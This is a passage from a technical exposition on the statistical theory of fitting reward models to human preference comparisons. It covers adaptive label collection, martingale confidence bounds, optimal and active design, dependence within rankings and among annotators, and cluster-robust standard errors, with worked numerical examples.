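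A short calculation shows when the penalty is enough by itself. Let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the error of the fitted reward, and measure loss in the penalized objective. The loss from training on $\hat r$ equals $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ times the variance of $e$ under some policy between $\pi_{\hat r}$ and $\pi_{r^*}$. If the rewards span a range of at most $M$, this policy gives no response more than $e^{M/\beta}$ times its probability under $\pi_0$. If, in addition, both responses in each compared pair are independent draws from $\pi_0$, then

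$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{e^{M/\beta}}{4\beta}\;\mathbb E\big[(e(a)-e(b))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side contains the squared error that the earlier bounds control, so for linear rewards the loss falls like $1/n$ without any confidence set. The 2025 greedy-sampling paper cited earlier also obtains guarantees for KL-penalized training directly from the fitted reward. Both results are consistent with the lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which concerns reward without a penalty. The constant in the bound on the loss depends heavily on $\beta$. For $M=2$, it is 1.8 at $\beta=1$ and about 1.2 billion at $\beta=0.1$.

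The penalty does not make the loss vanish in the four-response example. With a uniform $\pi_0$ and $\beta=1$, the penalized loss is 0.60 when $a_2$ wins its one comparison, and it averages about 0.18 however large $n$ becomes. The compared pairs in this example are not drawn from $\pi_0$. If they were, $a_3$ and $a_4$ would appear as often as the other two responses, so the data would cover all four, and both the greedy and the penalized policy would converge to their optimum.

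## Comparisons chosen in the light of earlier answers

Developers seldom collect all their comparisons at once. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle that Anthropic and Meta have repeated about once a week. The developer fits a reward model to the labels collected so far, trains a policy on it, asks annotators to compare the new policy's responses, and refits the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added 1.4 million of its own. Some developers also use *active selection*, in which an algorithm sends annotators the pairs for which the current reward model's predictions are least certain.

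Either way, earlier labels influence which pairs annotators see later. This changes the accuracy of the maximum-likelihood estimate but not how one computes it. The rule that picks each pair from past data drops out of the maximization, just as $\rho$ and $q$ did.

### A response dropped too early

Suppose response $a$, written in a new style, is exactly as good as $b$, so each comparison between them is a fair coin flip. In the first round, ten annotators compare the two. If $a$ wins at least five times, the retrained policy keeps using the new style, and annotators compare $a$ with $b$ another 90 times. Otherwise, the policy stops using the style and the 90 labels go to other pairs.

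| First round | Probability | Labels on $a$ and $b$ | Average win rate of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ wins five or more | 0.62 | 100 | 0.51 |
| $a$ wins four or fewer | 0.38 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Both cases together | 1 | | 0.44 |

The true rate is 0.50, so the estimate is biased against the new style. Later labels dilute a lucky start, but an unlucky start remains uncorrected. A larger second round doesn't help, because the average stays at 0.44 even with unlimited labels in that round.

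This breaks the concentration step in the proof of Lemma 3.1, which assumes that the noise is independent and has mean zero given all the pairs. Here the list of pairs depends on the results. If only ten rows compare $a$ with $b$, then $a$ won at most four of them, and each of those labels favors $a$ with probability 0.34 instead of 0.5. The labels are also dependent, because if $a$ won four of the first nine comparisons, it must have lost the tenth.

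### Conditioning only on the past

The repair is to look at each label at the moment it arrives. Given all earlier rows and the current pair, the label still follows its Bradley-Terry probability, so

$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon_i\mid \text{earlier rows},\,z_i]=0 .$$

The score $S_n=\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_iz_i$ is therefore a *martingale*, a running total whose next step has mean zero given everything so far. In the example, the number of wins for $a$ minus half the number of comparisons averages $-1.63$ when the policy drops the style and $+0.99$ when it keeps it, and these averages cancel when weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes. The bias appears only when we divide by the number of comparisons, which is larger after a lucky start.

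A bound on the estimation error has to perform a similar division, by the matrix $V_n=\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$, which depends on earlier noise. A *self-normalized* bound allows for this. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved one in 2011 for linear bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with noisy rewards. For preference labels it states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ at once,

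$$\|S_n\|^2_{(V_n+\lambda I)^{-1}}\le\frac12\log\frac1\delta+\frac14\log\frac{\det(V_n+\lambda I)}{\lambda^d}.$$

To prove it, fix a vector $\xi$ and define

$$W_n(\xi)=\exp\!\Big(\xi^\top S_n-\tfrac18\,\xi^\top V_n\xi\Big).$$

Given the past, each $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb E\,e^{s\varepsilon_i}\le e^{s^2/8}$ for every real $s$. Setting $s=\xi^\top z_i$ shows that a new row never raises the expected value of $W$. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and never rises in expectation has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$.

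The sharpest bound would come from the $\xi$ that best fits $S_n$, but one may not choose $\xi$ after seeing the data. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) identifies this mistake in a published theorem about sums of single numbers. Its correction tries a grid of values fixed in advance, which costs a second logarithmic factor. The vector proof instead averages $W_n(\xi)$ over a Gaussian distribution of $\xi$ with covariance $(4/\lambda)I$. The average also starts at 1 and never rises in expectation, and it equals

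$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^d}{\det(V_n+\lambda I)}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\!\Big(2\,\|S_n\|^2_{(V_n+\lambda I)^{-1}}\Big).$$

Requiring this to stay below $1/\delta$ and taking logarithms gives the bound.

### The price in labels

No feature difference is longer than $2R$, so the determinant is at most $(\lambda+4R^2n/d)^d$. Putting this into the remaining steps of Lemma 3.1 gives

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\frac\lambda nI}\le\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d\log\!\big(1+\frac{4R^2n}{d\lambda}\big)+2\log\frac1\delta}{n}}+2B\sqrt{\frac\lambda n}.$$

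For fixed pairs, the numerator under the root was $2d+3\log(1/\delta)$. With 100 features, $R=\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the new numerator is 2.9 times as large at 10,000 labels and 5.1 times as large at a million. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the logarithm but enlarges the last term. But the new bound holds at every $n$ simultaneously, so the developer may stop collecting labels whenever the results look good.

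Adaptive choice can widen the confidence interval for the reward difference of one particular pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, quote a fixed-design interval whose width is the pair's standard error times a logarithmic factor, with no further dependence on $d$. The self-normalized bound controls the whole parameter vector, so applying it to a single pair introduces a factor of $\sqrt d$, or 10 for 100 features. However, the fixed-design interval requires at least 4.8 million labels for 100 features at $\delta=0.05$.

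A developer can also avoid the problem by fitting the final reward model only to the last round. If the developer chose all of that round's pairs before any of its labels arrived, the pairs are a fixed design given the earlier rounds. When the last round holds half of all labels, this reduces the usable labels by a factor of two, a smaller loss than the logarithmic factor causes in the examples above. But the last round then has to cover every relevant feature by itself. In the two-round example, the abandoned style would have no estimate instead of a biased one.

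*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) sharpens the self-normalized bound for lopsided comparisons. It replaces $V_n$ with a matrix that weights each row by the variance of its label, and with $\lambda$ of order $d\log n$ the normalized score remains of order $\sqrt{d\log n}$. Deriving the same statement from the 2011 bound introduces an extra factor of one over the smallest standard deviation of any label, which is 20 if the smallest variance is 0.0025. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) removes the explicit dependence on $d$ by tracking the length of the normalized score, a single number, instead of the whole vector.

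### What the martingale argument still needs

The noise has mean zero given the past only if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the true reward stays the same. If annotators' standards change between rounds, or the deployed chatbot changes what people prefer, no single $\theta^*$ gives noise with mean zero in every round. If the model is misspecified, the choice of pairs also affects which reward fits best, and that reward in turn influences which pairs are chosen next.

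The argument requires each label's noise to have mean zero given the past, so it does not cover every kind of dependence. The condition fails when one annotator who likes long answers labels many rows, because the earlier labels help predict the next one. The rule for choosing pairs may use every earlier label but not the current one, so a developer who deletes rows after reading their labels also violates the condition.

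### Policies that gather their own data

Guarantees for adaptive methods combine the self-normalized bound with a counting argument. The uncertainty of a pair with feature difference $z$ is defined as $\|z\|_{(V+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. Labelling the pair multiplies $\det(V+\lambda I)$ by one plus its squared uncertainty. Since the determinant cannot exceed the limit given above, annotators can't keep getting highly uncertain pairs. With each squared uncertainty capped at 1, the sum over $n$ rows is at most $2d\log(1+4R^2n/(d\lambda))$. For 100 features and 10,000 labels, the average is at most 0.12 per row.

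Faury and colleagues apply this to *regret*, the total shortfall in success probability over $n$ rounds compared with always choosing the best option. Earlier bounds were of order $\frac d\gamma\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. Theirs is of order

$$d\sqrt n\,\log n+\frac{d^2}{\gamma}(\log n)^2 .$$

The constant $1/\gamma$ drops out of the leading term because an error in the reward barely changes the success probability where the logistic curve is flat. It remains in the second term, which still matters at realistic sample sizes. With ten features and $1/\gamma=1{,}000$, which Faury and colleagues consider typical of advertising clicks, the second term is larger than the leading term until $n$ reaches about 60 billion, ignoring constant factors.

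Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, extend the approach to comparisons of whole trajectories. In each round, their algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best according to the confidence set of Faury and colleagues. It then runs the two whose difference in expected features is most uncertain, and the annotator says which trajectory they prefer. If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, the total shortfall in reward is of order $d\sqrt n$, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the range of rewards. The average shortfall is then $d/\sqrt n$, so reducing it to $\epsilon$ takes about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. If the learner must learn this too, the bound gains terms that grow with the numbers of states and actions.

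Xiong and colleagues analyse iterative training with a KL penalty. In each round, the main policy is the best one for the current maximum-likelihood reward, and an "enhancer" policy supplies the second response in each pair. The enhancer differs from the main policy in the most uncertain directions, but only so far that its KL penalty relative to the main policy does not exceed the uncertainty it explores. After about $d^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ labels, up to logarithmic factors, the policy from at least one round is within $\epsilon$ of the best, whatever data the developer started with.

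With a fixed dataset and pessimism, the corresponding number is $d/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ times the square of the coverage term. Exploration thus replaces the squared coverage term with $d$, so with 100 features it gives the better guarantee once the coverage term exceeds 10. But the theorem also requires about $d\log d$ rounds or slightly more, which is roughly 650 rounds for 100 features, or more than twelve years at one round a week.

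If the starting data already cover the best policy well, Xiong and colleagues replace the enhancer with a fixed reference policy, which is much easier to implement. Their final bound for this variant accounts only for the coverage of the starting data, so it does not prove that the new labels help. They argue that the new labels should help, because the later policies produce responses closer to those of the best policy.

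### Choosing well without seeing any answers

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study active selection from a pool of prompts. Their algorithm always requests a label for the prompt and pair with the greatest uncertainty. Its reward shortfall on the worst prompt is at most of order $d/\sqrt{\gamma n}$, up to logarithms and powers of the parameter bound. They believe the factor $1/\sqrt\gamma$ is unavoidable because they measure the shortfall in reward rather than success probability.

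They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with two responses each. On 9,999 of them the responses differ by the feature vector $(1,0)$, and on the last by $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Under the true parameter, the first response's reward is 9.2 higher on every prompt. With 500 labels on randomly chosen prompts, there is a 90% chance that no label falls on the last prompt and that every label favors the better response. The maximum-likelihood estimate then puts all its weight on the first feature and strongly favors the worse response on the last prompt.

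The failure affects only one prompt in 10,000, so the average loss over prompts is below 0.001, and the proof holds only when there are far fewer labels than prompts. More importantly, the failure can be avoided without any earlier labels, because the features alone show that the last prompt is different, and one label on it would almost certainly correct the estimate.

The experiments of Das and colleagues leave the same question open. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen actively, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A sentiment classifier labelled every pair, always in favour of the response it scored as more positive, so the labels had no noise. The experiment shows that choosing informative pairs helps, but not whether adapting the choice to earlier answers does.

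Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose every pair before collecting a single label. An *optimal design* distributes the labels over the pool so as to minimize the largest value of $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ for any available pair. A classical theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz establishes that this minimum is $d$, however rare some features are. Suppose each pair differs in just one of 100 features and one feature appears in only one pair in 10,000. With 10,000 labels, random selection gives the rare feature one label on average, whereas the optimal design gives every feature 100. (The labels on one pair must come from different annotators to count as independent.)

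Scheid and colleagues show that the reward shortfall on the worst prompt is then at most of order $d/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that every method has a shortfall of at least order $d/\sqrt n$ on some problem, even if it chooses each pair after seeing all earlier labels, so choosing pairs adaptively does not improve the worst-case rate.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For 100 features and a million labels, the upper bound on the expected shortfall is 10 and the lower bound is 0.00017, while the shortfall itself cannot exceed 2. Part of the gap is avoidable, because Scheid and colleagues use a self-normalized bound, which a fixed design like theirs does not need. Lemma 3.1 applies directly, removes the logarithm and gives a bound of about 1.4 at 95% confidence.

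### When the answers do help

The lower bound concerns problems where the prompts and responses are available in advance and no reward difference exceeds 2. Outside these limits, earlier labels can be valuable. When rewards span a wide range, they help to find opponents of similar quality, which is how Chen and colleagues avoided an exponential number of comparisons. They also lead to policies whose responses were too rare in the original pool for any design to select. (Knowing the prompts in advance matters too. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time in an arbitrary sequence, no method can guarantee a vanishing shortfall on the worst one, since an important feature may appear too late.)

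Even within a fixed pool, using earlier answers to choose comparisons saves labels when some pairs are much harder to order than others. Zhao and Jun aim to predict the better response correctly in every pair. A pair therefore needs more labels only while the confidence interval for its reward difference contains zero, however wide or narrow that interval is. Their ideal design minimizes the largest ratio of a pair's standard error to its true reward difference. Since the true differences are unknown, the algorithm has to learn this design as labels arrive. They prove a bound on the number of labels in terms of the particular pairs and rewards, and its leading term is optimal up to a constant that depends on the range of rewards.

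Suppose each of 100 pairs depends on its own feature, and the reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. The last pair needs about 80 times as many labels as each of the others. An optimal design fixed in advance has to give every pair this larger number of labels, because it is chosen before anyone knows which pair has the small difference. The ideal adaptive design needs about 1/44 as many labels in total.

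The saving depends on the developer wanting every pair in the right order. Getting the close pair wrong lowers a policy's reward by only 0.1, so a developer who can accept that loss could stop after labelling the 99 easy pairs.

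## Labels that share a ranking, a prompt or an annotator

The martingale argument allows earlier labels to influence which pair is compared next, but they must not help predict that pair's label. Rankings violate this condition because if an annotator ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, the label for $a$ and $c$ is already determined.

### What a ranking is worth

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and developers often enter each pair as a separate row. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) calls this *rank-breaking* and describes it as a common technique for full rankings.

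Suppose the $K$ responses are equally good, so every order is equally likely. Response $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ when it is the best of the three, which has probability $1/3$. If the two labels were independent, the probability would be $1/4$. Their correlation is therefore $(1/3-1/4)/(1/4)=1/3$. Labels on two pairs with no response in common are independent.

What matters for the estimate is the variance of the score, a sum of terms $\varepsilon_iz_i$ in which the noise in a label multiplies a feature difference. Two terms reinforce each other only if both the noise and the feature differences are correlated. The differences $\phi(a)-\phi(b)$ and $\phi(a)-\phi(c)$ share $\phi(a)$, which gives them a correlation of $1/2$ when the responses are independent draws. Each pair shares a response with $2(K-2)$ others, so the variance of a ranking's score is

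$$1+2(K-2)\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\frac{K+1}{3}$$

times what independent labels would give. For $K=9$ this is 3.3, so the 36 pairs are worth about 11 independent comparisons. Software that treats them as 36 separate judgements reports standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.8.

Rankings still require less reading. An annotator who ranks nine responses reads nine texts, but would have to read 22 to make 11 separate comparisons of fresh responses.

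### InstructGPT's single batch

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this dependence caused problems in training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. To avoid this, they treated all pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, which also saved computation because the network processed each response only once.

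In the shuffled data, each of the nine responses appears in eight rows, so one pass trains the model on each response eight times. In 28 of the 36 pairs, the two responses are not neighbors in the ranking, so the other pairs already determine their order.

The same leak can inflate test accuracy. Suppose all nine responses are equally good, so no reward model can predict new rankings better than chance. If a developer holds out one of the 36 pairs at random, a model that has memorized the other 35 labels can infer the missing one 78% of the time and guess otherwise, for an accuracy of 89%. Keeping each ranking entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set avoids this.

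Putting a ranking's pairs in one batch changes the path of the optimization but not the sum of losses it minimizes. This reduces overfitting, but the 36 pairs still provide only as much information as 11 independent comparisons.

### Fitting the ranking or fitting its pairs

Zhu and colleagues compare two estimators for rankings. One maximizes the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. The other, which they attribute to InstructGPT, splits each ranking into pairs and minimizes the logistic loss as if the pairs were independent. They prove that both converge to the true parameter as the number of rankings $n$ grows.

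The split estimator converges despite the dependence because the order of any two responses in a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each term of the estimator's score therefore has mean zero, and so does the sum, because correlations between terms don't affect the mean of their sum.

This argument requires all the pairs, or a selection that does not depend on the outcome. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs that are neighbors in each ranking, to avoid redundant rows. In the earlier example with weights 6, 2 and 1 for $a$, $b$ and $c$, $a$ beats $c$ 86% of the time, but it is ahead in only 78% of the rankings where the two are neighbors. The ranking itself determines which responses are neighbors, so the selected labels no longer have the right probabilities, and collecting more rankings does not correct the error.

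The split estimator loses precision. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robots from a vision-language model's rankings, notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. The loss is easy to calculate when the responses are equally good. A full ranking consists of a best-of-$K$ choice, then a best-of-$(K-1)$ choice, and so on. As noted earlier, a best-of-$m$ choice is worth $2(m-1)/m$ comparisons, so the full ranking is worth $2(K-H_K)$, where $H_K=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K$.

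| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent comparisons, split | Worth in independent comparisons, full likelihood | Extra rankings the split estimator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 7 | 21 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 12% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 14% |

The increase approaches 33% for very long rankings. Few annotators would rank that many options, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare at most seven at a time.

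Zhu and colleagues prove in general that the full likelihood has the smaller asymptotic variance. (Their printed formula for the full likelihood's information matrix omits a factor of ½ that appears in their appendix, so it gives twice the correct value.) In their simulations, which used three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, both estimators converged. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four. The simulated rankings followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly and were independent of one another, which favors the full likelihood.

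The split estimator assumes less than the full likelihood, because it requires only that each pair follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators rank from the bottom, repeatedly discarding one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$. Every pair still has its Bradley-Terry probability, but the rankings as a whole do not follow Plackett-Luce. In the example with weights 6, 2 and 1, the split estimator converges to the true reward difference of 1.79 between $a$ and $c$, while the full likelihood converges to about 1.71. With many rankings, the full likelihood's small bias can outweigh its gain of a few percent in precision.

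### A gap in the printed proofs

The finite-sample bounds of Zhu and colleagues seem to favor the split estimator. With $\Sigma$ now averaging over all pairs in all $n$ rankings, each bound has the form

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{c_K\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

For the split estimator, $c_K=1$ and $\gamma$ is the same as for single pairs. For the full likelihood, $c_K=K^4$ and $\gamma=e^{-4RB}$. At $K=4$ and $RB=1$, ignoring $C$, these bounds imply that the full likelihood needs about 8,400 times as many rankings as the split estimator for the same guarantee, but the table shows it needs slightly fewer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their analysis of the full likelihood is loose.

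In the version of February 2024, the proofs of both bounds also contain a false step. As in the pairwise proof, the aim is to bound the score's squared length,

$$G^2=V^\top MV,\qquad M=\frac1{n^2}X(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top,$$

where $X$ stacks the feature differences of all $nK(K-1)/2$ pairs and $V$ stacks their noise terms. The printed proofs replace $M$ with the larger matrix $\frac{K^2}{n}I$. They then need a bound on $\|V\|^2$, and state that with high probability it is at most of order $K^2(d+\log(1/\delta))$.

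That cannot hold for large $n$, because $\|V\|$ grows with every ranking and the stated bound does not contain $n$. For the split estimator with equally good responses, every entry of $V$ is $\pm\frac12$, so $\|V\|^2=nK(K-1)/8$, which is 15,000 for 10,000 rankings of four responses.

The theorems survive if one keeps $M$, as the pairwise proof does. However many pairs there are, $M$ has at most $d$ non-zero eigenvalues, none above $K(K-1)/(2n)$. If every weighted sum $u^\top V$ has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $s\|u\|$, the inequality of Hsu and colleagues gives

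$$G^2\lesssim s^2\cdot\frac{K(K-1)}{2n}\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

For the full likelihood, Zhu and colleagues show that one can take $s=K$, which gives the $K^4$ in their theorem. For the split estimator, $s^2=K(K-1)/2$. Its loss also has $K(K-1)/2$ times the curvature of the loss for one pair, so the factors of $K$ cancel, which gives the printed bound.

A small refinement replaces $K^4$ with $K^3$. At each choice in a ranking, the absolute values of the noise terms sum to at most 1, so their squares also sum to at most 1, and $s^2$ is at most $K-1$. The bound still grows with $K$ even though the true error shrinks. For equally good responses and a fixed number of rankings, going from $K=2$ to $K=9$ reduces the typical error by a factor of 3.5.

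The repaired proofs assume independence only between rankings. They account for dependence within each ranking through $s$, and the same approach works for any other grouping of labels.

### The effective number of labels

Suppose each annotator contributes $m$ labels, the noise in each has variance $\tau^2$, and any two labels from one annotator have correlation $\rho$. The variance of an annotator's total noise is

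$$m\tau^2+m(m-1)\rho\tau^2=m\tau^2\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

If annotators are independent of one another, their variances add. With $n$ labels in all, the effective sample size is then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If 100 annotators each give 100 labels and $\rho=0.05$, the variance is $1+99\times0.05=5.95$ times what it would be under independence, so the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. Standard errors that treat all 10,000 labels as independent are too small by a factor of 2.4.

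A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible and describes quite ordinary differences between people. On a pair that splits annotators evenly overall, it arises if individual probabilities of preferring the first response vary with a standard deviation of 0.11, for example if half the annotators choose it 61% of the time and half 39%. (The formula covers only the extra variance. Annotator differences can also bias the estimate.)

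The effective sample size from one annotator is at most $1/\rho$, or 20 in this example, however many labels that annotator gives. Doubling the number of labels per annotator raises the total effective sample size from 1,680 to about 1,830, while doubling the number of annotators raises it to about 3,360. If the original 10,000 labels had come from 1,000 annotators giving ten each, the effective sample size would have been about 6,900.

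When annotators contribute unequal numbers of labels $m_g$, the formula still holds if $\sum_g m_g^2/\sum_g m_g$ replaces $m$. A prolific annotator can therefore lower the effective sample size. Suppose one person supplies 5,000 of the 10,000 labels and 99 others share the rest equally. The effective sample size is only 79, because the ordinary likelihood gives that one person's opinions half of the total weight. Deleting all of that person's labels raises it to about 1,440. Weighting each annotator's labels by $1/(1+(m_g-1)\rho)$ instead works better, giving an effective sample size of about 1,460.

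### When clustering does no harm

These calculations assume that all the labels bear on the same feature to the same degree. More generally, let $x_i$ be the difference in one feature on the $i$-th pair, and suppose this feature is uncorrelated with the others. The variance of its coefficient is inflated by

$$1+(m-1)\,\rho\,\rho_x,$$

where $\rho_x$ is the average product $x_ix_j$ over two labels in the same cluster, divided by the average of $x_i^2$. Both correlations have to be non-zero for clustering to matter. The formula assumes that the noise correlation is the same for any two labels in a cluster. In a ranking it varies from pair to pair, so the earlier calculation added the products one by one.

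Suppose annotators differ in how much they like long responses, and the developer records every pair with the longer response first. An annotator who likes length favors the first response too often, so the noise terms in that annotator's labels are positively correlated. The length differences are all positive, and if they follow a half-normal distribution, $\rho_x=2/\pi\approx0.64$. For the 100 annotators above, this inflates the variance of the length coefficient 4.2-fold, so the 10,000 labels are only as informative about that coefficient as about 2,400 independent labels. If the more accurate response is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, $\rho_x=0$ for accuracy, and the labels are as informative about the accuracy coefficient as 10,000 independent labels.

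(The order in which the developer records the responses makes no difference. Swapping the two responses in a row flips the sign of both the noise and the feature difference, which leaves their product unchanged.)

If separate annotators compare responses $a$ with $b$ and $a$ with $c$ to the same prompt, the feature differences are correlated, but the labels are independent given the pairs, so there is no inflation. If ten annotators label the same pair, the feature differences are identical and $\rho_x=1$, but the labels are still independent under a correct model, provided the annotators work separately. If all ten rely on the same mistaken fact-check, their errors are correlated and the inflation applies in full. Having few distinct prompts also limits which features the data cover, even when all the labels are independent.

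### Standard errors that allow for clusters

An analyst seldom knows $\rho$, and a single number can't describe every feature. The *cluster-robust* or "sandwich" variance avoids the need for one. For each cluster $g$, add up the score terms at the estimate:

$$S_g=\sum_{i\in g}\big(y_i-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top z_i)\big)z_i .$$

The estimated covariance of $\hat\theta$ is then

$$A^{-1}\Big(\sum_g S_gS_g^\top\Big)A^{-1},\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\hat\theta^\top z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top .$$

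If labels are independent and the model is correct, the middle matrix is approximately $A$ and the formula reduces to the usual $A^{-1}$. If labels within a cluster reinforce each other, $S_g$ is larger and the standard errors grow, but the estimate $\hat\theta$ does not change.

In the earlier case, one side wins 75 of 100 comparisons. If ten annotators gave ten labels each and chose that side 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 3 times, the estimated reward difference is still 1.10. Clustering by annotator, with the usual correction for the number of clusters, raises its standard error from 0.23 to 0.38. A 95% interval that treats the labels as independent runs from 0.65 to 1.55. The clustered interval, which also uses a larger multiplier because there are only ten annotators, runs from 0.23 to 1.97.

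The sandwich estimator needs many clusters, however many labels each contains, because its middle matrix is an average over clusters. With ten clusters of similar size and roughly normal totals $S_g$, the estimated variance of a coefficient has a relative error of about 47%. With 100 clusters, the error is about 14%. The problem is worse with many features. The $S_g$ add up to zero at an unconstrained maximum of the likelihood, so with 100 annotators the middle matrix has rank at most 99. If there are 100 features, the formula then gives a standard error of exactly zero for some combination of coefficients.

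The clusters should be the largest groups within which labels may depend on each other. If each annotator produces 50 rankings, clustering by ranking accounts for transitivity but not for the annotator's habits, while clustering by annotator accounts for both. When 100 annotators all label the same 100 pairs, it may be impossible to divide the rows into independent clusters, because each label shares an annotator with 99 others and a pair with another 99. An analyst can then compute the middle matrix once by annotator and once by pair, add the two, and subtract the version computed from single labels, which the sum counts twice. This requires many annotators and many pairs.

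### Guarantees with whole clusters as units

Lemma 3.1 holds for independent clusters of $m$ labels, with $n/m$ in place of $n$. If each of 100 annotators forms a cluster, $n/m$ is only 100. With 100 features, $RB=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the typical error in a reward difference is then about 14, although the error cannot exceed 4.

Assuming a limit on the correlation gives a tighter error bound. If the first response has a true win rate of 50% on every pair, Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 100 annotator totals, guarantees with 95% confidence that its overall win rate in the 10,000 labels is within 0.136 of the true value. This inequality uses only the range of each total, so it allows for annotators who give the same answer every time. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the totals, and at $\rho=0.05$ it guarantees an error below 0.040. The normal approximation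 gives 0.024. Only Hoeffding's bound holds without an assumption about $\rho$, which developers can estimate but not know in advance.

### All pairs from shared observations

Treating clusters as units works when the data divide into many independent groups, but in some datasets the pairs form a single connected group. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) studies such a case. The data are $n$ independent samples from a distribution with an unknown parameter $\theta^*$, each labeled good if its reward exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise. The labels contain no noise, and the reward function also depends on $\theta^*$.

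Comparing samples makes it unnecessary to know the threshold, because every good sample has a higher reward than every bad one. Jourdan and Flammarion therefore pair each good sample with each bad one and keep the parameters that order all these pairs correctly. With 50 good and 50 bad samples there are 2,500 pairs, but each sample appears in 50 of them, so the pairs are not independent. An earlier paper's proof for noise-free preferences between independent pairs therefore does not carry over.

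The new proof works with individual samples instead of pairs. A parameter orders every pair correctly exactly when some threshold on its reward separates the good samples from the bad ones. The parameter and threshold then form a classifier that makes no mistakes on $n$ independent labelled samples. Results from learning theory show that every such classifier has an error rate of at most order $1/n$ on new samples, up to a logarithm. Jourdan and Flammarion assume that, whatever the threshold, moving the parameter by a small distance $t$ changes the classification of a share of samples of at least order $t$. They verify this for normal and Laplace distributions. Under this assumption, the error in the parameter is also at most of order $1/n$, up to a logarithm. The paper also proves that no method can improve on the order $1/n$.

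Using each sample in only one pair would restore independence but make the estimate much less precise. Suppose samples come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and the half closest to the mean are good. If $x$ is good and $y$ is bad, the mean lies on $x$'s side of their midpoint. That midpoint is within a small distance $t$ of the mean only if $x$ lies just inside one boundary of the good region and $y$ just outside the opposite one, which has probability of order $t^2$. With 10,000 samples in 5,000 separate good-bad pairs, the nearest midpoint on either side is typically about 0.014 from the mean. With all 25 million good-bad pairs, it is about 0.0003 away, because the samples nearest the two boundaries are now paired with each other.

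Pairing does not work for exponential distributions, for example, because the smaller sample in a pair has the higher reward whatever the parameter is, so the comparisons contain no information about the parameter.

The fast rate also depends on noiseless labels. When labels instead follow a logistic model, as Bradley-Terry labels do, the error of regular estimators returns to order $1/\sqrt n$. Pairing every response that users liked with every one they disliked may turn 100 noisy ratings into 2,500 rows, but the rows contain no more information than the ratings.

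## Annotators who disagree and preferences that change

If every label comes from a different, randomly chosen person, the rows are i.i.d., and the variance inflation that repeated annotators cause disappears. But people may still have different preferences, and collecting more labels does not change that.

Take two responses, $a$ and $b$. For 30% of people, the reward of $a$ is higher by 5, and for the other 70% it is lower by 1. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The average reward difference is $0.3\times5-0.7\times1=+0.8$, in favor of $a$. But the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ is

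$$0.3\,\sigma(5)+0.7\,\sigma(-1)\approx0.298+0.188=0.486,$$

so the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to about $-0.06$, in favor of $b$. With 100,000 labels its standard error is 0.006. The 95% confidence interval then excludes zero, and the average of $+0.8$ is more than 100 standard errors away.

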